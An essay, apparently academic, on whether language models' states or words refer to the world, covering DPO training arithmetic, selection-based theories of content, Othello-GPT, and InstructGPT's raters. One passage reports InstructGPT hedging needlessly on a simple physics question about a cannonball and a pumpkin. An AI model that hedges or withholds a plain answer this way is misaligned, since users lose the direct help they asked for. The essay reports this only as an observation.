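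Selection can also depend on only one of several properties that usually occur together. A frog snaps at small dark things that fly past, most of which are flies. Frogs have kept this habit because flies are nutritious, not because they are small and dark. So a frog that swallows a drifting speck of dirt has failed, even though the speck was small, dark and airborne. Accurate answers and likely text overlap in a similar way. Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument requires that training kept the states that produce the answers because the answers were accurate, not merely because they were likely.

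### Canberra over Sydney

In the imagined case, training uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that learns from recorded choices without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived it from the goal that RLHF already had, which is average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. For any reward r, the model that best achieves this goal gives answer y to prompt x the probability

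π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x),

where π_ref is the starting model and Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1. Nobody can easily calculate Z(x), because it is a sum over every answer the model might give. Rafailov and colleagues avoided the problem by solving the equation for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x).

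The last term depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry formula uses the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, so this term cancels out. That leaves a loss that anyone can compute from the two models' probabilities:

loss = −log σ(β log[π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)] − β log[π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)]).

The penalty for moving away from the starting model remains, but *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that it is now implicit in the comparison with π_ref.

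Suppose the prompt is "What is the capital of Australia?" and the starting model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.2 and "Sydney" 0.3. A rater prefers "Canberra". Let β be 0.1. Before training, the tuned model is the same as the starting model, so both ratios are 1 and both logarithms are 0. The loss is therefore −log σ(0) = −log 0.5 = 0.693, whatever the two starting probabilities are.

Now suppose that training moves the log-ratio for "Canberra" to +1 and the log-ratio for "Sydney" to −1. "Canberra" has become about 2.7 times as likely as before, which brings it to 0.54. "Sydney" has fallen to about 0.37 of its earlier probability, or 0.11. The calculation is

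loss = −log σ(0.1 × 1 − 0.1 × (−1)) = −log σ(0.2) = −log 0.550 = 0.598.

The model used to favour the wrong city and now favours the right one by about five to one, but the loss has fallen by less than 0.1 because β is small. For "Canberra" to lead by one point on the reward scale, its odds against "Sydney" would have to grow about 22,000-fold. Each correction is also proportional to how badly the model currently ranks the pair, and that factor has only fallen from 0.5 to 0.45, so further training on this pair would keep raising Canberra's odds for some time.

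If the rater had preferred "Sydney", the same movements in the opposite direction would have given the same two losses, because the formula contains nothing about Australia. The arithmetic supports the claim that training makes a model's answers fit the raters' standard better, whatever that standard is. In the imagined case the standard is accuracy because Coelho Mollo and Millière stipulate that it is.

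Training might improve the model's answers about capitals by strengthening a state that carries information about where governments sit. Or it might teach the model to avoid a country's largest city, which would also give the right answer for Canada, Turkey and Brazil. Pairs about France and Japan, whose capitals are their largest cities, would count against this shortcut, so varied questions make it less likely. But only research on the inside of the model could show which states the training had strengthened.

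Williams describes research of this kind, in which Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick studied how language models complete a question about the capital of Poland. In certain layers the models added a particular vector to their current state, and without this step they would have output "Poland" instead of "Warsaw". The researchers then added the same vector when a model was about to name another country. This often made that country's capital a more likely output, as with Beijing for China, though it had no effect in 37% of cases. Ratings of answers about capitals could strengthen a mechanism like this.

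Suppose researchers fully explained the mechanism by finding a state in the model that varied with the facts about capitals and showing that training had kept the state because it varied with them. They would still need a philosophical argument that this history makes the state about capitals. According to the selected-effects theory, it does, but no calculation of losses can confirm or refute that theory.

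### Whether tuning is more token prediction

If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right that tuning only teaches a model to predict more tokens, the imagined model would never acquire a function related to Australia. Their description fits DPO better than it fits RLHF, because in DPO the model learns from given texts and the loss depends only on the probabilities of their tokens. But those texts include the rejected Sydney answer. Learning to predict the data would make both answers more likely, whereas DPO makes the Sydney answer less likely, even when it is the more predictable of the two. Rafailov and colleagues give a similar reason for using preferences at all. Developers may want a model to be aware of a misconception that half of all people share, without wanting it to repeat the misconception in half of its answers.

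Coelho Mollo and Millière also distinguish a model's proximate function, which is to predict the next token, from any ultimate function that it performs by predicting tokens. A telegraph clerk, for example, sends news only by pressing a key, but her employer may keep her on because her reports are accurate. Likewise, a tuned model still produces tokens one at a time, but that does not settle what training selected its states to do.

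Hattiangadi and Schoubye can reply that the model still lacks a concept of Canberra and any intention to mention it. Coelho Mollo and Millière do not claim that it has these, but they deny that a state needs either in order to refer. The appeal to token prediction therefore does not settle the disagreement.

### If Poland moved its capital

Suppose Poland officially moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, hardly anyone hears about it, and nobody retrains the model. Williams uses this case to separate two descriptions of what a model is doing. "Warsaw" is still a success if the model's task is to continue text as people would, since people go on writing it, but it is now a mistake if the task is to name the capital. The model behaves the same way under both descriptions, so we cannot tell from its behaviour which is correct.

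Williams's answer depends on how the model was trained. Pretraining corrects the model according to how its prediction differs from the next word in the text, so it does not select against the most likely continuation when that continuation is false. In RLHF, raters choose between answers based partly on what the answers mean and whether they are true. On this view, being wrong about Poland is a failure for a model tuned for accuracy, but a model with only pretraining can make the same mistake and still succeed at the task it was trained on.

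This gives Coelho Mollo and Millière some support from outside their own theory, because Williams examines a different family of theories, on which an internal structure represents something partly by sharing its pattern, as a map does. But the support is only partly independent, because Williams takes the account of success from Shea, and Coelho Mollo and Millière draw on Shea too.

The contrast between the two stages may also be less sharp than it looks. People write that Warsaw is the capital of Poland because it is. One could therefore say that a state which helps a model predict this sentence survived because of a fact about Poland. In both stages the algorithm responds only to something that people produced, text in one case and choices in the other, and the facts had an influence on what they produced. (Whether choices select for truth or for what raters take to be true is a further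 difficulty.)

A defender can answer that the influence is much weaker in ordinary text. Williams notes that people often talk about things that are absent, past, merely possible or fictional. A novelist who moves the Polish government to Kraków has not made a mistake, and a model that predicts her next sentence has to follow her. The imagined raters only compare answers for accuracy, so a fact about the world explains their choices far more often. This is a good reason to think that feedback selects for accuracy more strongly than pretraining does, though not obviously a reason to think that pretraining doesn't select for it at all.

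### What the raters supply

None of this requires raters to pass the word "Canberra", or their thoughts about the city, to the model. The model had the word before they saw its answers. The raters supply a standard of success, which the model's own states come to meet.

A dog trained to find explosives is a helpful comparison. The handler knows which suitcase holds the explosive and gives the dog a treat when it sits beside that suitcase. After enough training, some state in the dog's brain has the function of detecting explosives. The handler's knowledge helps explain how the state got this function. But the dog has not borrowed the handler's concept, and the handler probably cannot smell the explosive. If the handler later forgot everything about explosives, the dog's state would still be about them.

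In a communication chain, by contrast, each speaker takes over a referent from an earlier speaker, and much of the argument about language models concerns what taking over requires. That question does not arise for selection. A rater who prefers the Canberra answer helps determine which of the model's states survive, and on the selected-effects theory the model need not intend to follow her usage or even know that she exists.

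The comparison fails in one respect, because the dog smells the explosive for itself, while a text-only model's states carry information about Canberra only because people have written about Canberra. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept this and treat the model as a further link in a chain of testimony. The information therefore comes to the model second-hand, and without the text the ratings would have nothing to select. But the function of using that information to answer accurately does not come to the model second-hand.

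The theory also has the surprising implication that a language model can control a robot without the robot's body helping the model's states refer to things. In the system SayCan, a language model breaks an instruction such as "bring me an apple" into steps for a robot to carry out. The robot's successes and failures had no effect on the model's states, because nobody trained the model on them. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that the robot's body does nothing to make those states refer to apples. They say something similar about CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with captions, because its training sets no standard beyond matching them correctly. On their view, a text-only model whose raters check facts may be better connected to the world than a model with a camera or an arm.

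### Othello-GPT and the argument from pretraining

In the 2023 version of their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière rested their case mainly on RLHF. They suggested that examples in a prompt might also set a standard of accuracy, and they thought it plausible, though more speculative, that pretraining alone could be enough in a few domains such as games. The revised version has two main arguments. The first, based on ratings, is the argument from post-training, by which they mean everything that follows pretraining. The second, the argument from pretraining, develops the earlier speculation about games.

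Their example is Othello-GPT, which the 2023 version mentioned in a footnote. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained this model only on lists of moves from Othello, a board game in which players trap and flip each other's discs. The lists name squares but never show the board, and the researchers did not give it the rules. It still learned to predict legal moves. The researchers could read the position of the discs from its internal states, and when they altered those states, the moves it predicted changed to suit the altered board.

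Coelho Mollo and Millière explain this with their distinction between proximate and ultimate functions. The model's proximate function was to predict the next item in the list. Tracking the board was the most efficient way to do that, so training selected states that tracked it, and this tracking became an ultimate function of those states. They add that the rules of Othello concern pieces and positions in a small world of their own, and are not rules of language.

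It matters here that the internal states affect what the model does. Williams describes a study by Abdou and colleagues, who found that the similarities among language models' internal states for colour words modestly resembled those among the colours themselves. "Violet" and "purple", for instance, would be closer together than "violet" and "olive". But the way people use colour words has a similar pattern, and a model might rely on that pattern alone. Williams holds, as do Coelho Mollo and Millière, that a match between an inner pattern and an outer one does not amount to representation. The evidence from Othello-GPT is better because changing the model's internal board changed its moves.

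Othello is also an unusually favourable case. A complete list of moves fixes the position exactly, so a model that tracks what the list implies also tracks the board, and vice versa. No body of text fixes the capital of Poland in this way, because the government could move while the text stayed the same. Li and colleagues also generated many of their games with a program, so those games never involved physical discs. Othello-GPT may show that pretraining can produce states about positions in a game, but that falls far short of showing that it can produce states about coconuts.

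If the argument from pretraining works, feedback presumably adds something of its own where likely text and true text differ. Pretraining gives a model little reason to stop saying "Sydney" in a context where people usually say "Sydney", but the imagined raters give it one. When likely text is also true, as in Othello, prediction may already have selected the states that accuracy requires.

That answer may still overstate the effect of feedback. A model that predicts text well has to predict both encyclopaedias, where Australia's capital is given as Canberra, and careless forum posts, where it may be given as Sydney. Pretraining could therefore have produced a state that separates the correct answer from the popular mistake. Ratings would then only make the model rely on this state when it answers questions.

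On the selected-effects theory this would still be a change, because a thing can acquire a new function without changing much itself. Feathers, for example, probably kept animals warm before any of them flew. If accuracy now explains why the model keeps using the state, the state has a new function. But this is a weaker conclusion than the argument from post-training seemed to support. The state may already have been about Canberra, and the ratings may have changed only what the model does with it.

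### Two models with the same weights

If what a system represents depends on its history, two systems can be exactly alike and still represent different things. The best-known illustration is Donald Davidson's Swampman, a perfect duplicate of a person that forms by chance when lightning strikes a swamp. Swampman talks just as the person did, but because he has no past, a strict selected-effects theory implies that his inner states have no functions and so represent nothing.

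Coelho Mollo and Millière apply the same idea to language models in a case they call Swamp LLM, in which chance alone produces a network whose weights match those of a trained model. They hold that the network's states are not about anything, however sensible its output looks.

A second case, Lucky Pre-Training, is a harder test of Coelho Mollo and Millière's claims about feedback. One model goes through pretraining and then preference tuning. Another goes through pretraining only but, by coincidence, ends up with the same weights. They assess each state separately. A state in the second model has content if its counterpart in the first owes its content to pretraining, but not if the counterpart owes its content to preference tuning.

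So the two models might both answer "Canberra" after identical calculations, and yet the state behind the answer might refer to Canberra in only one of them. Many readers will find this hard to believe. No test of the models' behaviour or examination of their weights could reveal the difference, and knowing about it would not help anyone predict what either model will say next.

The difference does help explain how each model came to be accurate. The rated model gives accurate answers because raters preferred them, while its twin does so by luck. Someone asking why a model is reliable would want to know which of these is true. Other theories of reference also allow identical systems to differ in content, as with the two models on Earth and Twin Earth that had the same weights but used "water" for different liquids. Anyone who rejects Lucky Pre-Training because identical systems must have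 identical contents would have to reject those theories too.

The unrated twin might soon acquire content. As *The Concept of Representation in ML* explains, Shea accepts that a new Swampman would have no settled content at first but thinks he could acquire it by interacting with his surroundings and learning from feedback. The same should hold for the twin if raters began to compare its answers. Its DPO loss on the Canberra pair would start at 0.693 even though it is already accurate, because the formula compares a model only with its own starting point. Training would then reinforce states that already worked.

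It is unclear how much of this reinforcement would be enough. The twin has hardly any history of being corrected for accuracy after one rating and plenty after a million, but the theory gives no threshold in between. This is a problem for anyone who thinks that a state either refers to Canberra or does not, but less of one if content can be settled to different degrees, as Shea's treatment of Swampman suggests.

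### Unrated models that seem to write meaningfully

Lederman and Mahowald object to Coelho Mollo and Millière that models without RLHF also produce apparently meaningful text. The unrated twin is an extreme case of such a model. Lederman and Mahowald describe the view they reject as one on which human intentions ground a model's reference because RLHF aligns the model with human goals. Coelho Mollo and Millière's revised paper instead relies on selection, and raters could select states that track capitals without intending to give the model anything.

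But the objection does not depend on that reading. If an unrated model writes that Canberra is the capital of Australia, the sentence seems to be about Canberra. Coelho Mollo and Millière have a partial reply, since they no longer say that everything depends on ratings; pretraining may have given some of the model's states content. But they claim this only for limited domains, and unrated models seem to write meaningfully about almost anything.

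A better reply is that a text's seeming meaningful is only weak evidence that it is meaningful. Lederman and Mahowald deny that a sentence blown into the sand by the wind means anything, so they cannot treat how a text looks as decisive. Their stronger reason for thinking that unrated text is meaningful is their theory that its words derive their meaning from the training text.

That theory concerns the words a model puts out, whereas Coelho Mollo and Millière start from the states inside it. An unrated model's "Canberra" could refer to the city because it copies a word that people used, even if nothing inside the model had the function of tracking the city. Both views could be right about this model, but then Coelho Mollo and Millière could not say that without ratings its sentences would be about nothing. Ratings would matter to whether the model has contents of its own, which is a narrower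 question than whether its words refer.

### Grindrod's doubt about a marginal procedure

Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, agrees that pretraining does not give a model world-involving functions. He imagines a sophisticated artificial language in which no expression stands for anything. A model trained on text in this language could become very good at predicting it and write convincing new text. So success at prediction does not require a connection to the world.

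But Grindrod also finds it odd that fine-tuning should supply what is missing. He calls it a "relatively marginal procedure" and points out that it isn't what makes today's models impressive. Before anyone had fine-tuned GPT-3, for example, it improved on the best results for a range of language tasks, including those of earlier fine-tuned models. He concludes that theories of mental content are the wrong place to look for an explanation of why models' outputs are meaningful. He thinks they are meaningful because of how they depend on an existing language, which doesn't require feedback from raters.

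Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that impressive output and intrinsic meaning are separate. Many simple animals have states that represent things, and a complex system might produce impressive output without any such states. A small change in training could therefore affect meaning greatly while barely changing performance.

This seems right, but it does not quite answer Grindrod's argument. He denies that meaning requires a certain level of performance. He reasons that we ask whether these models mean anything only because they perform so well, so it would be strange if the answer depended on a procedure that contributes little to their performance. But the reason we ask a question need not determine its answer. A painting's beauty may lead someone to ask whether Vermeer painted it, and the answer may depend on a fact about the canvas that has nothing to do with its beauty.

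Grindrod's artificial language is also less of a problem for the argument from pretraining than it first appears. Nothing in that language depends on how the world is, so a model has nothing beyond the text to track. English text, however, depends on the world, and Othello transcripts depend on the state of a board. The example shows that good prediction is possible without reference, but it leaves open whether prediction sometimes selects states that track something outside the text.

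A more serious version of the worry is that tuning may affect too few of the model's states. Selection gives a function only to the states it acts on. If raters compared only answers about capitals, the model might end up with states that refer to capitals and none that refer to coconuts. Comparisons on a wide range of subjects would help, but the easiest way for a model to become more accurate about all of them at once might be to write less like a forum post and more like an encyclopaedia. Tuning would then have selected a state that tracks which kinds of text tend to be reliable. That state would have a world-involving function, because reliability depends on the facts, but it would not be about Canberra, and tuning would have left the model's states for Canberra largely unchanged.

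## InstructGPT and its forty raters

Real raters have never judged accuracy alone. When OpenAI built InstructGPT in 2022, about forty people did the rating, and during training OpenAI told them to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. Developers have changed their methods a good deal since then, but *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* describes in detail who the raters were and what they did, so the project is a good case for examining what human feedback conveyed in practice.

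### How OpenAI chose and instructed its raters

OpenAI hired the raters as contractors through Upwork, a site for freelancers, and Scale AI, a company that sells training data. Candidates first had to flag sensitive passages, rank several answers to the same prompt, and write their own answers to delicate requests. The researchers did the same flagging and ranking, and looked for candidates who agreed with them about 75% of the time. They marked the written answers out of seven and looked for a score of six. Candidates also named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. The researchers treated the cut-offs as soft and used their judgement to make the final choice. None of these criteria concerned knowledge of cooking, geography or medicine.

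Nineteen raters answered a voluntary survey. Of these, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. About three-quarters were under 35, and nearly nine in ten had a university degree.

OpenAI revised the written instructions several times. The published extract comes from the final evaluations, for which the researchers made truthfulness and harmlessness the top priorities. It defines a truthful output as one that contains accurate information and doesn't mislead the user. In borderline cases, raters were to ask themselves which output they would rather get from a customer assistant who was trying to help them. OpenAI generally told raters to skip comparisons that required expertise they lacked, though some used a translation service to judge simple requests in languages they could not read.

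Raters contributed to two of the three datasets:

| Dataset | Training prompts | Source of the prompts | What raters added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 12,725 | 11,295 from raters, 1,430 from customers | A written answer |
| Rankings | 33,207 | 6,623 from raters, 26,584 from customers | An order for four to nine answers |
| Reinforcement learning | 31,144 | Customers | Nothing |

Few of the customers' prompts were questions of fact. Nearly 46% of those in the rankings dataset asked for writing such as an advertisement or a story, and only about 15% asked a question. One sample prompt requests a story in which a bear goes to the beach and makes friends with a seal. A rater who prefers one such story to another is not checking either against facts about the world.

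Two raters who compared the same answers agreed 72.6% of the time. OpenAI also hired a second group without a screening test and did not train on their choices. These raters agreed with one another 77.3% of the time. To save money, OpenAI had only one rater judge most comparisons, which left no second opinion to correct the first.

### Written answers and ranked answers

The demonstrations were short, averaging 38 tokens when a rater had written the prompt and 88 when a customer had. Including those the researchers held out for validation, they total about 620,000 tokens, roughly the length of five novels. The amount of distinct text was smaller, because the researchers often built several examples from one instruction.

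When a rater writes "coconut" in a demonstration, she means coconuts. The model learns to predict her sentence just as it learned to predict sentences from the web. So if pretraining text passes on reference, whether through a communication chain or by something like copying, demonstrations do so in the same way. They add a little more text to the route Rhee traces from people's dealings with things, through language, to a model's weights.

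They are unusual in that their writers want a model to learn from them. This doesn't help meet Kripke's condition, which concerns the intentions of whoever receives a name.

Rankings contain none of the rater's words. OpenAI's interface also asked raters to score each answer out of seven and to say, for example, whether it gave harmful advice, but the formula for training the reward model uses only the ranking. Other preference datasets typically record only the choice and, at most, when it was made, according to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026).

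Still, a ranking can depend on meaning without containing any. A publisher's reader might tick "yes" or "no" on each manuscript and never add a comment. After ten years, the firm's list would reflect how she understood the manuscripts, though she wrote none of the books. Someone who could not read would have produced a different list. If the raters' meanings reached InstructGPT through the rankings, they did so in this way, by helping to explain why some texts ranked above others.

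### How much the rankings could carry

A rater who ranks four answers produces six pairwise comparisons, and one who ranks nine produces 36. OpenAI trained the reward model on all of these pairs, but they are not independent, because if a rater ranks C above A and A above D, then C also ranks above D. When the researchers shuffled the pairs into one large dataset, the reward model overfit after a single pass, learning the particular examples rather than the general pattern. They solved this by training on all the pairs from a prompt together.

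Information theory gives an upper limit on what the rankings could tell the model. Nine answers have 9! = 362,880 possible orders, so picking out one of them takes

log₂(9!) ≈ 18.5 bits.

Rankings of nine answers for each of 33,000 prompts can hold at most about 610,000 bits, or 76 kilobytes, which is usually much less than a phone photo. If every rater had ranked only four answers, the limit would be 4.6 bits per prompt and 19 kilobytes in total. Raters could also mark answers as tied, which raises the limit for nine answers to about 94 kilobytes.

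Disagreement reduces the useful amount further. Suppose that raters share a standard and that each departs from it independently and equally often. They would then agree about 73% of the time if each followed the standard 84% of the time, since 0.84² + 0.16² ≈ 0.73. On this assumption, one comparison tells us

1 + 0.84 log₂ 0.84 + 0.16 log₂ 0.16 ≈ 0.37 bits

about the standard, where a perfectly reliable rater would have given a whole bit.

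Pretraining used hundreds of billions of tokens. Even if each token carried only one bit, a hundred billion of them would hold 12.5 gigabytes, more than 160,000 times the 76-kilobyte limit. The model therefore can't have learned much geography or cookery from the rankings. They could not even have contained a list matching each of 50,000 words with one of 50,000 things, which would take nearly 16 bits per word, or about 98 kilobytes.

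Reinforcement learning for the largest InstructGPT model also took little computation, less than 2% of what OpenAI had used to pretrain GPT-3, the model it started from. Grindrod therefore had some reason to call fine-tuning marginal. But fine-tuning had a large effect on behaviour. Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Demonstrations and rankings both contributed to this result, though both were tiny compared with the pretraining text. A small amount of information can have a large effect when it selects among things a system can already do.

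### Why a name needs so few bits

Someone who thinks raters connect words to things can reply that whether a word refers to something does not depend on the amount of information involved. Parents choosing between Ruth and Esther need one bit to name their daughter, and people can then use the name to talk about her. A ten-volume biography of an imaginary person contains millions of bits but refers to nobody. So the small amount of information in the rankings does not show that they left the model's words unconnected to the world.

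This is correct, but the parents' decision connects the name to the girl because they can see her and have a name ready, not because of the bit. A rater only matches a prompt with an answer, and both are text. A ranking can connect a word to a thing, as naming does, only if something in the model is already related to that thing and the ranking just has to select it. Coelho Mollo and Millière's theory allows this, because feedback can give a new function to a state that pretraining produced.

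The capacity calculation is therefore evidence against the idea that ratings supply connections one word at a time, but ratings could still change many words at once, for instance by making the model rely on whichever of its states go with accurate statements. Such a change might take very few bits. But this reply gives the raters a smaller role, because the less information the change needs, the less it can depend on what each of them knows about coconuts or capitals.

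### Whose judgements the rankings passed on

InstructGPT's researchers wrote that the preferences it had learned included those of the raters, OpenAI's staff and the customers who wrote the prompts. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, separates three roles raters might have. On the extension model, raters stand in for the designers in cases the designers have no time to judge. They should answer as the designers would, and the designers can overrule them when they don't. On the evidence model, raters may know something the designers don't, so their disagreement gives the designers a reason to think again. Their evidence might concern a fact, such as the right dose of a drug, or a community's opinion, such as whether it finds a joke offensive. On the authority model, raters' choices count because of who the raters are. Coyne compares raters in this role to a small legislature,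 and thinks they would have to be a random or representative sample of the public.

Coyne writes about the norms for using ratings and does not discuss reference. Any lesson about inherited meaning is an inference from the three models, not part of Coyne's account.

Coyne classes InstructGPT as extension. OpenAI's researchers chose raters partly for agreeing with them, wrote the instructions and answered questions about hard cases in a shared chat room. They also wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences". The fit is not perfect, since the researchers also asked candidates which groups' sensitive speech they could recognise, which suggests an interest in knowledge the researchers lacked.

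If extension is the right model, then the standard behind a word like "helpful" belonged to the designers. A rater who would have used the word more narrowly had reason to follow their usage during the job. Any meaning that she passed on would be largely theirs, and she would be an intermediary. (Whether designers' intentions can give a model's words meaning without raters is a further question.)

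InstructGPT hedged needlessly when asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed. It replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately, then listed several factors and possible outcomes. The researchers suspect that it hedged partly because they had told raters to reward humility about what one knows. If they are right, raters who knew what would happen to the pumpkin helped pass on the researchers' preference for caution instead.

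Extension causes a problem when the designers are wrong about the facts. If they had believed that Sydney was the capital of Australia, raters who answered as the designers would have would have preferred "Sydney". Training would then have selected states that track the designers' beliefs, which match the facts only when the designers are right. Coyne allows an exception when designers want raters to follow an independent standard instead of the designers' own opinions, and OpenAI's definition of truthfulness seems to require this. Designers should then choose raters who are good at applying the standard. OpenAI's screening did not test for knowledge, so it fits the exception only in part.

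*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an Anthropic project that Coyne lists as evidence. The researchers mostly let raters decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. Early on, about twenty people had produced roughly 80% of the data. The researchers chose which raters to keep by how sophisticated and varied their conversations with the model were, and did not remove anyone for disagreeing with the researchers' own judgments. When they later compared a sample of their own choices with the raters', the two matched only about 63% of the time.

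When a rater and a researcher disagreed about which answer was more helpful, the rater's choice went into training. If ratings pass on a meaning of "helpful", it would be the raters' meaning here. But the reward model may not preserve how any one person uses the word. In the same sample, the largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the raters did, plausibly because training on many people's choices averages out their individual quirks. The language model would then receive something close to common usage, which already appeared extensively in its pretraining text.

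The evidence was thinner on questions of fact. Bai and colleagues told raters that lying isn't helpful, but did not expect them to do much fact-checking. Raters often preferred answers with broken links, though they could have found the problem by clicking them.

Neither project gave raters authority in Coyne's sense. A clearer case is "jury learning", a 2022 method in which Gordon and colleagues let a developer choose which groups of people should determine a system's verdicts, and in what proportion. Authority would matter most for words whose application a community can settle by decision. In 2006, for example, the International Astronomical Union voted for a definition of "planet" that excluded Pluto. Raters with similar authority over the word "offensive" would help decide what it applied to, rather than only report it. But no such authority could make Sydney the capital of Australia,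 so the authority model offers little help with most of the words in an encyclopaedia. It is also hard to see how forty contractors could have had such authority, since OpenAI's researchers said the group did not represent everyone the model would affect.

### Who rates now

According to Lambert, professional workforces now produce the preference data for the most popular models. A typical contract might run for six weeks with weekly deliveries, and developers must book work in mathematics and programming weeks ahead. Lambert reports that leading laboratories still treat human preferences as a competitive advantage, although academic studies have found that preferences from language models work about as well.

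Models now write most demonstrations, with some exceptions among the hardest problems, because they can write better answers than most people can supply in large numbers. The demonstrations were the part of InstructGPT's feedback in which raters used words and meant something by them. Developers still pay people for choices, but these contain no words. People also still write some text, such as prompts or marking criteria for an AI judge.

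The workforce has also become more specialised. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) describes start-ups that pay white-collar professionals to teach their jobs to AI models. One of them, Mercor, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, though for training data in general, not just ratings. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) finds that workers in the better-paid part of the industry include professionals dealing with layoffs, writers without enough work and recent graduates with advanced degrees. Working conditions may limit how much of their knowledge reaches the models. Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a union report on US data workers, lists time pressure, inadequate training and unclear evaluation metrics among its complaints.

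In 2022, OpenAI told raters to skip anything they did not understand. Developers who hire a pharmacist to compare answers about doses want her to judge what other raters would have to skip. In Coyne's terms, hiring such experts looks like a move towards evidence about facts, and Coyne recommends the evidence model for such questions. It also brings actual rating closer to that of the imagined raters who judged only accuracy.

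### Raters who have only read about it

The pharmacist learned most of what she knows about drugs by reading. She may have seen patients react badly to a dose, but she learned how often this happens from published trials, because no single person could observe enough cases. Coyne counts first-hand knowledge, testimony and expertise as credentials for judging facts. First-hand knowledge plays little part in knowing some facts. A visitor to Canberra can see Parliament House, but she knows that the city is the capital because people have told her or she has read it on signs.

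Coelho Mollo and Millière do not require raters to have encountered the things they judge for their ratings to refer to those things, as their uranium example shows. Few ratings would qualify if they did. A thought experiment in their 2023 paper bears on what experience could add. Scientists fit millions of people at birth with an implant that records everything they perceive and do, then train a model to predict the next few seconds of the recordings. The recordings are a much richer source than text, but Coelho Mollo and Millière deny that this is enough to make the model's states refer to things in the world, since the model still only learns to continue data that people produced.

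If a full record of human experience is not enough, then a rater's relevant experience can't be enough either. Some of OpenAI's Filipino raters had probably opened a coconut, but the rankings don't record that. Their experience could affect the model only by changing which answers they preferred.

A rater's choice sometimes draws on direct experience, as with the rater who knew from her own frying how hot oil behaves. The choice of a rater who has only read cookery books also depends on how oil behaves, because her books would have given different advice if it behaved differently. But her choice depends on it only through published writing, which may also be in the model's pretraining text. Wittgenstein imagined someone who buys several copies of the morning paper to check that what it says is true. A rater who checks an answer against a web page that the model has already learned from risks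 making the same mistake.

The danger is smaller when the written sources conflict. Some web pages give the right capital of Australia and others the wrong one, and a rater who knows which to trust adds something by choosing between them, even if she has never been to Australia. Much of an expert's advantage probably comes from knowing which sources to trust. The pharmacist can tell a sound trial from a bad one and recognise a rule of thumb that her profession gave up ten years ago.

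First-hand knowledge matters most where nobody has written the facts down, or where most of what people have written is wrong. A joiner may know that the order of assembly that every manual recommends leaves no room for the last clamp. When she marks down an answer that follows the manuals, she adds information that the pretraining text lacked. But a model can use her choice only if it sometimes produces a better order for her to prefer.

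Suppose instead that the joiner and someone who has only read the manuals make exactly the same choices. Their ratings are then identical, so training on either set gives the same weights. A theory that takes history into account could still distinguish the resulting models, as Coelho Mollo and Millière do with the twin that had the same weights by luck. But their theory requires that the choices depended on the facts and that training kept a state for that reason. Choices based on reading can meet both conditions if the manuals depended on how the joints behaved.

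## A name invented by the model

A communication chain can carry a name to a language model only if somebody has already used the name. Lederman and Mahowald looked for names that nobody had used before. They asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, to play a guessing game in which it picked a historical person, made up an unrelated name for that person, and gave true facts under the new name without revealing who it was. GPT-4 wrote about "Marion Starlight", who was born in the eighteenth century, wrote a famous pamphlet against the French monarchy, played a critical part in the Revolution, grew paranoid, worked with the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction of 1794. Readers who know the period will probably guess Maximilien Robespierre.

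As far as anyone knows, no earlier writer had called Robespierre "Marion Starlight". In an earlier draft, Lederman and Mahowald suggested that researchers could confirm that a name is new by using models whose training text they control. If the name refers to him, it did not get its referent from earlier uses, as "Peano" could, and no rater had approved an answer that used it for him. Lederman and Mahowald call this the novel reference problem.

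The man who named his aardvark "Napoleon" gave a new name rather than borrowing the existing one, and GPT-4 also had to give a new name. Koch's idea that a model's design can replace the intention to defer doesn't help here, because the design works by making the model continue existing usage and this name had no existing usage.

Lederman and Mahowald's other example doesn't involve Robespierre either. A model draws a picture out of typed characters, names its parts, and describes the picture using those names. Suppose it draws a boat and gives the name "Zib" to a row of slashes under the hull. Nobody could have already named that row or rated a sentence about it, because it didn't exist until the model typed it. Lederman and Mahowald expected models to be able to do this because models had done well on similar tasks. A model does something similar whenever it names a new variable in a computer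 program.

The model already has a name for Robespierre, who appears often in its training text. The row of slashes does not appear there, but it is in the text the model is processing. This is a rare case in which the model does not depend on a human having come across the thing first.

### What ratings of other names could do

If the model has no thoughts of its own, the new name must get its meaning from someone else's thoughts. Lederman and Mahowald quickly dismiss raters as the source, because they expect a model without preference tuning to do the task about as well. But raters could contribute without giving feedback on this particular name. If feedback on truthfulness gives a model a general function of producing true statements, as Coelho Mollo and Millière argue, that function can cover cases that never came up during the feedback. Similarly, a dog that learned to find explosives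 in a few dozen suitcases is still doing its job when it sits to signal explosives in a new one.

They describe an experiment that supports the same point about names. Hill and colleagues (2020) trained a program that could move around a simulated space. It looked at unfamiliar objects and received a sentence such as "This is a dax" for each one. The researchers then moved everything, told the program to pick up a dax, and rewarded it if it succeeded. It learned to use a new name after a single encounter. The rewards had produced a general ability to attach names to things, so the program could use a new name before it had been rewarded for using that name.

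Preference tuning might do something similar for a language model. Raters comparing stories will tend to prefer those in which a name keeps referring to the same character. Over many comparisons, this could select states that keep a new name attached to whatever the model introduced it for. Pretraining could select them too, since novels and mathematics textbooks constantly introduce names and then use them consistently. This is a reason to think Lederman and Mahowald are right about unrated models.

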